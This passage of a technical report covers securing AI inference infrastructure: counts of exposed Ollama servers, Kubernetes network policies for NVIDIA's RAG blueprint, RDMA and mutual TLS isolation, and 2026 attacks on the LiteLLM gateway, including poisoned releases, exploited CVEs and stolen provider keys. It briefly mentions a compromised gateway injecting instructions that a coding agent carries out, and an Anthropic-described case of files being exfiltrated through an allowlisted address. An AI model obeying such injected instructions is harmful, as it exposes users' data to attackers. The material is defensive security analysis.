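| Rapid7, 10 November 2026 (Cornelißen) | Model lists of open Ollama servers | 4,209 of 7,675 showed traces of strangers | Decoys attract strangers too |

The table's counts for Ollama range from just over 5,200 to 175,108. The higher figure is a total over almost ten months and includes machines that were online only briefly. Many were on home connections, whose addresses can change, so the same computer may appear several times. SentinelLABS also identified a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, which is a better guide to how many were reachable at any one time.

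That core also casts doubt on the 22-fold increase that insecurestack reported. It compared its April 2026 result with 1,139 hosts that Cisco Talos, another security company's research group, had found through Shodan in September 2025. insecurestack acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this can't explain so large an increase. Better recognition probably explains most of it, because SentinelLABS's scans covered much of 2025 and found a core roughly as large as insecurestack's April 2026 total.

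Open ports are also poor evidence that someone can use a model. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), an academic measurement study, counted a server only if the program gave a recognisable reply and there was evidence of a model, and warned that a port scan alone is not enough. Marr's test was stronger because it sent the Ollama servers a prompt, which 31 percent answered. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN found a web login on only 2 percent of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. This does not show that strangers could use the other 98 percent, since a server without a web login may still check for a key in some other way, or have no model to offer.

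Some of the servers in these counts are decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake servers that the company Vectoral set up to look like open installations of vLLM, Ollama and the AI gateway LiteLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6 percent of the addresses sent requests to generate anything. Most requests only checked what was on the server, such as which models were available. Fourteen decoys would hardly affect a count of thousands, but other companies also run decoys, and neither SentinelLABS nor Marr describes removing them.

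Nearly all these figures come from security vendors, which benefit when the problem looks large. Rapid7's evidence is the hardest to dismiss because strangers had left models or markers on the servers. It may understate the problem, since someone who only sends prompts leaves nothing in the model list. But none of these scans shows how many vLLM servers had the video flaw or how many llama.cpp RPC ports were open. They also don't cover internal company networks, where, as Faisal points out, an intruder on any machine may be able to reach the RPC port. Operators can check their own servers by requesting the model list from outside the company and trying the internal ports from an ordinary office computer, both of which should fail.

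## Dividing a retrieval pipeline into network segments: the NVIDIA RAG blueprint

Blocking office computers from an inference stack's internal ports can still leave those ports open to every service inside the stack. This is usual on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Every program in the cluster can connect to every other one unless the operator adds rules to restrict connections.

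VMware's *From Infrastructure to Agents*, a 2026 series of hands-on posts, includes firewall rules for closing these paths in a retrieval pipeline. Engineers call dividing a network this finely microsegmentation. The design is a useful worked example, but VMware sells the firewall that applies the rules, and nobody tested the finished build by attacking it. It doesn't show that companies with such rules lose less in a break-in.

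The engineers installed NVIDIA's RAG blueprint, a ready-made retrieval pipeline, on two machines with four H100 processors each. Its RAG server does the same job as the purchasing assistant's application, but also uses a ranking model to sort the passages that the search returns. Only the best passages go to the language model, which has 49 billion parameters. New documents come in through an ingestor, which passes them to a processing service with four more models for reading scans, page layouts, charts and tables. Redis holds the task queue, and MinIO stores the uploaded files. The blueprint normally keeps its vector database in the cluster, but the engineers used Elasticsearch on a separate virtual machine. This simplifies backups but means that every search has to leave the cluster.

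### How Kubernetes applies a rule

Kubernetes runs containers in pods. Each pod holds one container, or a few that belong together, and has its own network address. The address changes whenever Kubernetes replaces the pod, so rules identify pods by labels, which are short tags such as "app=nim-llm". According to *Network Policies*, a page in the Kubernetes 1.36 manual, a network policy selects pods by label and lists which pods and addresses they may connect to or accept connections from, and on which ports.

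Kubernetes only stores the policy. A network plugin has to turn it into packet filters on each machine, and if the plugin doesn't support policies, Kubernetes accepts the file but the policy has no effect. VMware used Antrea, a plugin that runs a virtual switch on every machine and checks packets as they enter or leave a pod. A central console sends Antrea the rules, and changes took effect within 15 seconds. The engineers warn that the operator must also bind the rules to the cluster, a step that is easy to miss. Otherwise, the console accepts the rules but never sends them.

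A pod that no policy selects can open or accept any connection. Once a policy selects it for outgoing traffic, it can open only the connections that some policy lists, and the same goes for incoming traffic. A policy that selects every pod and lists nothing is therefore a default deny. The operator has to set a default deny for each direction, because a policy for incoming traffic doesn't restrict outgoing traffic. Both the sender's outgoing rules and the receiver's incoming rules must allow a connection between two pods.

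Standard policies can only add permissions, so one policy can't block a connection that another allows. They also can't log refused connections. VMware relies on Antrea's own rule format, which can both override other policies' permissions and log refusals.

### Rules for three services

VMware's default deny covers only incoming traffic. For outgoing traffic, its rules block only connections to the Elasticsearch port, from every pod except the RAG server and the ingestor. A compromised pod could still send documents to the internet unless another firewall stopped it. The pseudocode below keeps VMware's ports but denies traffic in both directions by default.

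```
every pod in the pipeline:
    refuse all incoming connections not listed below
    refuse all outgoing connections not listed below

RAG server:
    accept from  web page                  port 8081
    connect to   embedding model           port 8000
    connect to   ranking model             port 8000
    connect to   language model            port 8000
    connect to   Elasticsearch             port 9200
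    connect to   file store                port 9000
    connect to   task queue                port 6379
    connect to   cluster's name service    port 53

ingestor:
    accept from  web page                  port 8082
    connect to   document processing       port 7670
    connect to   embedding model           port 8000
    connect to   language model            port 8000
    connect to   Elasticsearch             port 9200
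    connect to   file store                port 9000
    connect to   task queue                port 6379
    connect to   cluster's name service    port 53

language model:
    accept from  RAG server, ingestor      port 8000
    connect to   nothing
```

The other services need matching entries. The ingestor calls the language model to summarise new documents. The language model doesn't need outgoing connections because its files are already on storage attached to the machine. VMware lets any source call the RAG server and the ingestor. The stricter version accepts calls only from the web page, which works if users don't need to reach these services any other way.

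When the RAG server searches Elasticsearch, the connection has to pass two firewalls. The second is outside the cluster, where pod labels mean nothing. Normally a gateway at the cluster's edge also replaces the source address of every outgoing packet with one shared address, so the outer firewall couldn't tell the RAG server from the web page. Antrea gets around this by giving the RAG server a fixed address of its own:

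1. The RAG server sends a packet to port 9200 on the Elasticsearch machine. The virtual switch finds a rule that permits this.
2. The switch replaces the pod's changeable address with the fixed one and tags the packet for a separate subnet.
3. The gateway leaves source addresses from that subnet alone.
4. The firewall at the Elasticsearch machine recognises the address as the RAG server's and lets the packet in.

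Other plugins can do this too. Tigera's *Configure egress gateways, AWS* describes the same technique for Calico Cloud.

Under the stricter rules, the language model has no outgoing permissions, so if an attacker captures it and tries to reach Elasticsearch, the switch on the model's own machine drops the packet. VMware tried to demonstrate this kind of block, but its engineers addressed their test packet to port 9200 on the RAG server instead of to Elasticsearch. They injected the packet at the language model's pod and traced it across the network to the second machine, where the default deny dropped it. The test shows that the default deny blocks unlisted connections to the RAG server's pod, but not whether the language model could reach the database.

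A second test used the right destination. The web page's pod tried to connect to Elasticsearch, and a log from 3 April 2026 shows the outer firewall dropping five packets, so that firewall evidently works. But a rule inside the cluster should have stopped the packets first. VMware's table lists 22 rules, but its engineers count 21, leaving out the rule that should have applied. They may have added that rule after the test, or switched it off to let the packets reach the outer firewall.

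### What port rules miss

An intruder can do a lot of harm over permitted connections. Because VMware lets any source call the RAG server, an intruder who controls the scan-reading model could query the server for the contents of the supplier's contract. The stricter rules prevent that, but they don't stop an intruder who controls the RAG server from misusing it, and its job is to search the whole archive. A port rule also can't let the RAG server read from Elasticsearch but not write to it, since both use port 9200.

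In *Meshlib*, Mostafaei and Van Liempd (2026) give the example of a login service that needs to look up accounts held by another service. Creating an account uses the same port, so an intruder in the login service could create one and use it to return later. To prevent this, a proxy applies a rule to the HTTP requests themselves, reading each one and passing only the permitted types.

When Mostafaei and Van Liempd tested the plugin Cilium, checking HTTP requests roughly tripled both delay and processor use, mostly because the proxy had to parse every request. Checking ports added almost nothing to either. They propose putting the HTTP check inside the receiving program, which parses the request anyway. Their version had the lowest delay of four systems on a test application with 37 services, but it is a prototype for Java programs, and each service's developers have to build it in.

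Name lookups leave another gap. A default deny on outgoing traffic also blocks DNS, which turns names into addresses, so operators usually have to open port 53 to the cluster's name service. If that service forwards lookups of outside names, an intruder can encode stolen data in the names and receive it at an outside server. Nothing in the pseudocode needs an outside name, so the name service could refuse those lookups for these pods. Services that call an outside provider need hostname-based rules instead.

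Containers share their machine's operating system kernel, so an intruder who breaks out of one and takes over the machine can switch off the filters, read other pods' memory and probably send packets from the RAG server's fixed address. The inner firewall and the address that the outer firewall checks both depend on the machine that runs the pod, although VMware calls the two firewalls independent. The build runs its pods on only two machines, so a takeover of one would expose much of the pipeline. Even without a break-out, Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on, and with most plugins the label rules don't apply to pods that use the machine's own address.

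### Direct memory transfers between machines

Packet filters in the kernel have no effect on remote direct memory access (RDMA), because network cards using it copy data between two machines' memories without going through the kernel. Operators use RDMA when a model is too large for one machine. VMware's language model fits on one machine, so its pipeline does not need RDMA.

*RDNet* (You, Seo and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary network plugins can neither detect which containers exchange data over RDMA nor stop them. In one test, a hostile container flooded a server with RDMA connection requests, and the server stopped accepting new ones after 1,017. The kernels on both machines detected none of this traffic. The paper's own plugin attaches a small program to each container that checks its calls to the RDMA library before they reach the network card. It blocked unauthorised operations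 and reduced speed by less than 5 percent. But it assumes that containers use the standard library, so an intruder who brought other software to drive the card might bypass it.

Separating the traffic in the fabric (the network cards and switches that connect the machines) is safer. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, did this on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. Each workload gets a numbered virtual network. The network card adds this number to outgoing packets, and the switches deliver them only to members of the same network. The card ties each permission to an identifier that code inside the container can't change.

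Two containers on the same virtual network could communicate until the team changed the network number on one side. The team then gave a third container a victim's identifiers and had it try to listen in, but the network card's software blocked the connection. The separation added no measurable delay. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds with or without it, compared with 2.22 for programs running outside Kubernetes. The team also served a model with 405 billion parameters from two machines, and it ran faster than under two standard set-ups. Watson and colleagues attribute this to accidental tuning, so the result doesn't show that isolation improves speed.

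The operating burden was heavier. Each network card could support only three isolated pods. Finished jobs kept their network numbers until someone deleted them, which gradually used up the available numbers. Pods that need RDMA also had to run in a privileged part of the cluster, which the team concedes undermines the isolation. An intruder in such a pod can more easily reach the host machine, and from there could probably obtain another workload's network number.

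Other fabrics have similar controls. NVIDIA's management software divides an InfiniBand network into partitions, and only machines in the same partition can communicate. Juniper's *Type 5 EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Implementation* describes a design that separates tenants' traffic at the switches of an Ethernet network. Both approaches suit a provider that rents whole machines to different tenants, but they don't separate two pods on one machine.

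### Mutual TLS

A packet filter accepts connections based on their addresses but does not encrypt the traffic. In VMware's build, the RAG server connects to Elasticsearch over plain HTTP, so anyone who can intercept traffic between them could read the contract clauses in the search results.

Services usually exchange workload identity certificates through mutual TLS. Like the ordinary TLS that protects web pages, it encrypts the traffic, but it checks the caller as well as the server. It would therefore stop someone who could use the RAG server's address but lacked its certificate, but not an intruder inside the RAG server, who would have the certificate.

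Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Comparison of Service Mesh Frameworks*, measured how mutual TLS affected performance under load, looking at the slowest 1 percent of requests. When the programs handled mutual TLS themselves, delay rose by at most 3 percent, though processor and memory use rose to as much as double. Many companies prefer a service mesh, a layer of proxies that manages the certificates without changes to the programs. The four mesh configurations tested increased delay by 8 to 166 percent. Much of the delay in the slowest configuration came from extra work it did by default, such as parsing HTTP. One of the four, Cilium, was designed not to encrypt traffic between pods on the same machine.

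These figures are two years old, and newer versions may do better. Even the worst result was a delay of less than 0.4 seconds, at 3,200 requests a second. The purchasing assistant would handle far fewer questions, and its language model may need several seconds to write each answer, so users would hardly notice the delay.

### Cisco's lab study

Cisco (2026) built a comparable pipeline in Atlanta and described it in a case study dated 31 August. One cluster runs the language models and a vector database, and a second runs Cisco's software for inspecting prompts and answers. The design denies traffic in both directions by default. An HTTP-level rule lets an application send only one type of request, to a shared gateway where the inspection happens, so a direct call to a model would fail.

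The design should work this way, but Cisco had not yet recorded a test in which the rules block a pod's attempt to make a forbidden connection. The firewall at the outer edge was in its rack but not configured, and the RDMA cards were installed but unused. Cisco states these gaps, which makes the study more useful than one that reports only successes.

The most important gap concerns outbound traffic. Cisco writes that prompts and answers "never leave the enterprise", but also that the "independent egress capture" that would prove this is not part of the current phase. Its tests show that the inspection works on the company's own machines, but they don't show that nothing gets out. The inspection software also needs outgoing connections to Cisco's cloud for policies and event data, and a rule that allows a connection can't show what is sent over it. Settling the question would require recording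 everything that leaves the network while test prompts run through the pipeline, then accounting for every connection.

### Containment against cost

How much the rules above limit an intruder depends on which service the intruder compromises. The table applies them to two services and assumes that the intruder stays inside the container.

| Captured service | Can connect to, without rules | Under VMware's rules | Under the stricter rules |
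|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Every pod, Elasticsearch, outside addresses | Web page, RAG server, ingestor, outside addresses | Nothing |
| RAG server | Every pod, Elasticsearch, outside addresses | Web page, ingestor, three models, Elasticsearch, file store, task queue, outside addresses | Three models, Elasticsearch, file store, task queue, name service |

The stricter rules help most with the models, which matters because inference servers have had serious flaws like those in vLLM. An intruder there could still read the passages in incoming prompts but couldn't search the rest of the archive. The rules help least with the RAG server, where an intruder would lose the direct route out but could still read the whole vector database and return stolen text in the server's answers.

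Port rules add almost no delay, but keeping them correct takes work because many mistakes produce no error message. For example, Cisco uses an empty entry under incoming traffic in Cilium's rule format to block all connections, but the same entry in a standard Kubernetes policy allows them all. VMware's rule for its four document-reading models selects them by a label that, according to Cisco, every NVIDIA model service carries. If so, the rule also lets the document processor call the language model.

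The fixed outgoing addresses also cause faults. Broadcom's *Antrea Egress Intermittent Network Connectivity Loss Due to Multiple Matching Policies* describes a pod that repeatedly loses its connection when it matches two address rules, because Antrea can't rank the rules. Logging adds load as well. Cisco's pipeline cluster produced 130,000 to 160,000 security events a day, and the team limited exports from the other cluster because its log system couldn't take them all.

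For a pipeline of this size, writing about twenty rules is a modest effort to keep a compromised model away from the document archive, provided the rules cover both inbound and outbound traffic. HTTP-level checks add more overhead, so they make most sense on the few connections where a permitted caller could do the most damage, such as the one to the vector database. After every change, the operator should attempt a forbidden connection from each pod to the real destination to confirm that it is blocked.

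## The AI gateway as the single way out: LiteLLM in 2026

In the purchasing assistant, only the AI gateway may connect to the internet. This makes it a good place to control what leaves the network, but also an attractive target. In 2026, attackers twice got malware into official releases of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. They also exploited several flaws in its code to steal keys and mine cryptocurrency.

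### What a gateway does and what it holds

If every application called outside models directly, each would need its own provider keys and its own opening in the firewall. A gateway replaces them with one route. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, a study from the cloud security company Wiz, explains that organisations use LiteLLM to manage keys, enforce budgets and monitor usage in one place, through a single interface to more than 100 providers. A question from the purchasing department would pass through such a gateway in four steps:

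1. The application sends the prompt with a virtual key, which the gateway issued to the department and which no outside provider would accept.
2. The gateway looks up the key in its database and checks which models the department may use and how much of its budget is left.
3. The gateway runs any guardrails, which are checks on the text of prompts and answers.
4. The gateway attaches the company's real provider key, forwards the prompt and records the cost.

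If the virtual key leaks, a thief still needs a connection to the gateway and can spend only what is left of the department's budget. An administrator can cancel the key without disturbing other departments. But the firewall has to block every other route to the provider, or a developer with their own API key can bypass the gateway.

The drawback is that one program now holds a key for every provider, handles every prompt and answer, and often connects to internal tools. Its database stores the virtual keys, and anyone with the master key has administrator rights over everything. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", the class of system they should guard most closely. An intruder can also alter the answers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows how a compromised gateway can insert instructions that a coding agent such as Claude Code then carries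 out.

In March, LiteLLM reported that some custom guardrails had caused it to log callers' keys in plain text. Administrators could read the keys in the spending logs, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system.

Wiz found LiteLLM in 36 percent of cloud environments (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). The share that runs it as a gateway is probably lower, because programs can also use LiteLLM as a library without the gateway.

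### Poisoned packages in March

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index for Python packages. They had an upload token from an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build process. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when the gateway started, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. It collected provider keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers' domains, one of which resembled LiteLLM's own.

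LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were online for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC. Wiz reports almost three hours, from about 8:30 to 11:25. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* counts 46,996 direct downloads in 46 minutes, probably including many repeats. Companies that ran the official container image were not affected because it pins the versions of its components. Openwall (2026) published an advisory telling everyone who had installed and run the packages to assume that their credentials had leaked.

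An outbound allowlist on a gateway would have stopped this malware from sending anything, since no company would have approved those domains. It would not have protected the build servers and developers' laptops that also install Python packages, and these machines usually have much freer internet access.

### The SQL injection flaw in April

The next problem, CVE-2026-42208, was an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's own code for checking a caller's key. SQL injection lets an attacker put part of a database command into an ordinary input so that the program runs it along with its own query. A gateway has to check the key before it knows who is calling, so an attacker probably could have exploited the flaw with just a connection to the gateway and no valid key. The gateway's database holds virtual keys and can also hold provider keys.

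The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, according to LiteLLM, and version 1.83.7 fixed it. Many careful users had just installed an affected version, because LiteLLM had advised people in March to go back to 1.82.6 or earlier and had then released 1.83.0 as a clean replacement. Both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 were free of malware but had the SQL flaw.

### Flaws that attackers exploited from June

Two other flaws involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The first, CVE-2026-42271, was in a feature that tests the connection to a tool before saving its settings. The settings could include a command to start the tool, and LiteLLM ran it without checking it. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in June, as Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes.

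In April, LiteLLM's developers had played down a closely related flaw in the same feature because an attacker needed a valid key. They restricted the feature to administrators in version 1.83.7. Then researchers reported CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web framework Starlette that could let a caller skip LiteLLM's authentication. An attacker who combined it with the first flaw needed no key. LiteLLM's developers fixed their side of the problem in version 1.84.0 and say the bypass worked only under three specific conditions. Even so, attackers evidently used the combination, which outside researchers linked to the ransomware group Qilin.

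The second MCP flaw, CVE-2026-59822, was a mistake in a separate login check. Some callers present a token from an outside service such as GitHub, and LiteLLM can't verify those tokens itself. When a token failed LiteLLM's check, LiteLLM assumed it came from an outside service and let the caller in, so any token worked. The caller could then use any tool the operator had opened to all users. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for "low-risk" tools and gives internal knowledge bases as an example. The manufacturer's contract archive might well count as an internal knowledge base. Shriki confirmed the flaw on hundreds of gateways, and it is now also in CISA's catalogue.

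Wiz used decoys to record attacks on both flaws. In one, the attackers used the connection test to download and start a cryptocurrency miner, then returned a valid response so the test appeared to succeed. That response also contained the output of their commands, disguised as a tool description. Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the download but not the response. Other attackers read the master key from the running program's memory.

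Real companies had similar break-ins. The security company Darktrace found an Amazon cloud server named "LiteLLM-Proxy" mining cryptocurrency on 12 June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The server had permission to use Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* reports that Darktrace saw suspicious use of the account's credentials the next day but couldn't confirm that the two incidents were connected.

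### Microsoft's August report

On 26 August, Microsoft published the most detailed account of an attack. It covers three break-ins, one of them at a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft is highly confident that the intruder entered through the exposed gateway, and says the evidence is consistent with an exploit combining CVE-2026-42271 and the Starlette flaw.

The intruder first read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These included provider keys, the master key and the database password. The malware tried three programs in turn to send them out, in case one failed. It then installed a miner and removed competing ones. Next it used the database password to copy the tables of models and virtual keys, and sent them out in small pieces. Finally, the intruder added their own login key to keep access to the machine.

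Almost every step after the first needed a connection that a gateway has no reason to make. The malware contacted bare IP addresses, an unusual port and domains set up to receive stolen data. Denying outbound traffic by default would have blocked the miner's download and most of the theft. The case shows how much an intruder could take from a single program, though one gateway can't show how common such attacks are.

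Another of the three break-ins involved RAGFlow, a program for building retrieval pipelines. The attacker altered the function that saves provider keys so that it also sent them each new key. A company that entered replacement keys before rebuilding the machine would have exposed those too. It is safer to cancel the old keys with the provider at once, rebuild the machine, and only then enter new ones.

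### How many gateways accepted the example key

Many attackers don't need to exploit a software flaw. LiteLLM's setup guide includes an example master key with an instruction to replace it, but some operators don't. In February 2026, Wiz used the search engine Shodan to find 3,074 internet-facing LiteLLM gateways, and 294 of them (9.6 percent) accepted the example key.

The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that 191 of the 294 gateways that accepted the example key had no master key set and would have accepted anything, which leaves 103 that kept the example. Setting a master key also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without one treated every caller as an administrator.

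This was a single scan in February, and nobody has a current figure. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz believes most were decoys or test systems, so the higher count isn't evidence of growth. February's sample may have contained decoys too, and a decoy meant to attract attackers would probably accept the example key. Like the scans of inference servers, the February scan leaves out internal networks.

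Attackers look for these gateways. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes requests designed to make a gateway send its master key to an outside address. When Zenity tried the method on a real gateway, it worked if the operator had set no master key or kept the example key. Operators can block this attack in a minute by setting a long random key.

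### From administrator to cloud account

Someone with the master key can read the provider keys and may also be able to take over the cloud account. LiteLLM lets an administrator create a route that forwards requests to any address, without checking whether the address is internal. In Wiz's tests, an administrator could point such a route at the metadata service and receive the machine's cloud credentials.

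The newer version of the metadata service does not stop this attack, though it would have stopped the one in the LMDeploy case. A LiteLLM administrator controls enough of the forwarded request to meet the service's extra requirements. A narrow cloud role still limits the damage, because the thief can do only what the role allows, such as calling two specific models.

The Hacker News found no report of anyone using this method against a real company. LiteLLM's developers have not changed the feature because they regard administrators as trusted. Their view is partly reasonable, since the feature exists to forward requests, but it assumes that only trusted people become administrators. That was not true at the 191 gateways with no key.

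### How serious is CVE-2026-59821?

The same assumption is behind a disagreement over another flaw. LiteLLM lets administrators write guardrails in Python. Its test page checks the code for dangerous operations before running it, but until version 1.82.0 LiteLLM skipped those checks when an administrator saved a guardrail for real use. Shriki used this to run code as root, the most powerful user, inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM's maintainers rated the flaw Low and said it requires a highly privileged account.

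| Rated by | Score | CVSS version | Privileges an attacker needs | Effect on the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's maintainers | 2.1, Low | 4.0 | High | Low |
| GitLab | 4.7, Medium | 3.1 | High | Low |
| Red Hat | 7.2, Important | 3.1 | High | High |
| NVD | 7.2, High | 3.1 | High | High |

OSV's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) gives the maintainers' rating, GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) gives GitLab's, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives both Red Hat's and NVD's. All four ratings are based on the attacker needing high privileges, so that requirement can't explain the gap between them. GitLab and Red Hat use the same version of CVSS and differ only in how much harm they think the attacker could do.

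On that point, Red Hat has the better case. It argues that someone who can run any code inside the gateway controls it completely and can read all its secrets. GitLab's description of the flaw also mentions arbitrary code execution and exposed secrets, which is hard to reconcile with a low effect. Code inside the container can also use the gateway's network connections and cloud role, and can stay there after the company changes the master key. Running code therefore adds to an administrator's access, although the maintainers could reply that it adds little because an administrator can already read the provider keys.

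Requiring a privileged account also gave no protection on older versions running without a master key, because every caller had those privileges. LiteLLM's security policy excludes such setup mistakes, which is reasonable for scoring a flaw, but those gateways were still exposed. Obsidian Security later combined three other flaws to turn an ordinary user into an administrator who could run code, a combination that scored 9.9.

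### A second poisoned release in October

On 21 October, LiteLLM published malware again, this time through its own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key.

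An attacker used the key on 10 October. The agents proposed code changes, so the tool held a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. A token limited to proposing changes in a few repositories would have been enough, but the tool's token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. With it, the attacker could change any repository and steal two engineers' tokens.

Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week so that any two engineers could release a version and fixes could go out faster. The attacker had tokens from two engineers. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

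This release got past two defences. The first was using the official container images, which were safe in March but contained the malware in October. The second was signature checking. After March, LiteLLM had begun signing its images and telling users to check the signatures, but in October the release system itself signed the malicious version. A valid signature shows which system published a file, so it doesn't help when an attacker controls that system.

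The malicious package was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Wiz's count in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected company had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

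### What a thief does with a provider key

Security companies call the theft of model time LLMjacking. Read and McCarthy (2026) followed one case from start to finish in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*. The attacker used a key that a company had stored with one of at least nine AI development platforms that disclosed security incidents in October, not a key from a LiteLLM gateway.

Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone made a single test call from a home internet address. For the next four days the thief made only a few calls, apparently to confirm that the key still worked. The thief then tested which models were available and, over thirty hours, used the key to make about 800,000 calls to Bedrock, roughly 90 percent of which succeeded. The calls stopped when someone dealt with the key.

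The owner's firewall couldn't stop this, and neither could a gateway's budgets, which apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. For a stolen provider key, the limits that matter are those the provider enforces. This key's permissions allowed calls to be routed to any region, which spread the load enough that only about 6 percent of calls hit a rate limit. A rule that accepted the key only from its usual network would have refused the first test call. Even without that rule, an alert on the call would have given the owner four days to cancel the key.

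### Controls for a gateway

The easiest control is to limit who can reach the gateway. Few companies need to expose it to the internet, and the purchasing assistant's gateway has only two legitimate callers, the application and the ingestion job. The management pages should be reachable only from administrators' machines. X41 D-Sec (2026), a security company that reported another code execution flaw in the guardrail feature, recommends the same separation. These limits would have kept outsiders from exploiting any of the LiteLLM flaws above, even before anyone had discovered them. They would not have stopped the two poisoned releases, because operators installed those themselves.

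Keys should grant limited access and expire quickly. Microsoft recommends giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit, and keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. A secret store would have thwarted the first step of the attack Microsoft observed. It helps less against intruders who can read the gateway's memory, because the gateway has to hold a provider key in memory to use it. A key that expires within an hour limits the damage in both cases. If a provider issues only permanent keys, the company can set a spending limit with the provider and replace the keys on a schedule.

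The gateway's cloud role needs permission to call the approved models and very little else. Operators should block the metadata service if the gateway can get its credentials another way, as programs on Kubernetes often can. If the gateway needs the metadata service to reach Bedrock, the narrow role has to limit what an attacker could do with those credentials. X41 D-Sec notes that LiteLLM's default image runs as root, so running the container as an ordinary user also helps.

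The gateway needs outbound rules as much as the services behind it do, though it is easy to exempt because its purpose is to reach the internet. A gateway like LiteLLM needs only a short list of destinations, which are those in the purchasing assistant's table plus its database, a secret store and any approved tools. The rule for the outside provider should name that provider and allow only the standard port for encrypted traffic.

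Microsoft suggests sending permitted outbound traffic through a firewall that filters by hostname, and monitoring DNS lookups for hidden data. These rules would have stopped the March malware from sending out what it stole from a gateway, but they can't stop an intruder from reading data in the gateway's replies or misusing an approved provider's own functions.

Updates are harder to get right, because operators who delayed them stayed exposed to flaws that attackers were exploiting, while those who installed new versions at once risked getting malware. On 15 October, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, passed on advice to patch immediately. Six days later, the newest version contained malware. Both malicious releases were gone within about three hours, so a rule to wait one day before installing any new version would have avoided them. Leaving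 a known flaw open for that long is a reasonable risk on a private gateway, but a day is a long time on a public one.

LiteLLM now releases its most serious fixes through a private registry first, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. In its most recent posts, it also announced three to four weeks of fixes following a review by the security company Trail of Bits. Until the public fixes arrive, operators without access to the registry will run vulnerable gateways without knowing what is wrong with them, and will depend on their network rules for protection.

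## Outbound rules for approved providers: Microsoft Foundry and Claude Cowork

The purchasing assistant's gateway may connect to only one outside provider. A firewall can enforce that rule in several ways, most of which check only a request's destination. In a case that Anthropic described in May 2026, files went from a user's folder to an attacker's account through an address that the allowlist had to include.

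### Four places to check a connection

When the gateway sends a prompt to the provider, it takes four steps:

1. It asks a DNS server for the address behind the provider's hostname, for example api.provider.example.
2. It opens a connection to that address, usually on port 443.
3. It begins a TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up encryption. The first message normally includes the hostname in readable form, because one address may serve many websites and the server has to know which certificate to present. Engineers call this field the Server Name Indication, or SNI.
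4. It sends the encrypted request. This contains a method (such as GET to fetch something or POST to send something), a path that selects one of the provider's functions, the provider key and the prompt.

A company can apply a rule at any of these steps.

| Where the rule applies | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | The name a program looks up | Connections to an address the program already has |
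| Address | Destination address and port, for any kind of traffic | Which of several sites at that address the program wants |
| Server name | The hostname the program gives in the handshake | Whether that name is true, and everything in the request |
| Decrypting proxy | Method, path, key and content | Data that the program encrypted separately before sending it |

Cloud services change their IP addresses often, so operators usually write a hostname in an address rule and let the firewall look up the current address. According to Microsoft, Azure Firewall refreshes these addresses every 15 seconds and drops an old one 15 minutes after DNS stops returning it. Such rules work for any protocol, including database connections. But large hosting services put many customers behind the same address, so a rule that allows traffic to one customer may also allow traffic to the others.

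A firewall can use server-name rules to tell those customers apart. AWS's firewall reads the name from the SNI field in encrypted traffic and the HTTP Host header in unencrypted traffic, but doesn't do a DNS lookup to check that the name matches the destination address. Ordinary software gives the right name, but malware can give an approved name while connecting to another address. AWS advises adding separate IP address rules to prevent this.

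Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, suggests combining server-name rules with a DNS allowlist so that programs can't look up an unapproved site's address. This helps less against malware that already has the address, such as the malware on the LiteLLM gateway, which connected directly to IP addresses. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* describes a newer option that gives more protection by checking which hostname the destination address came from.

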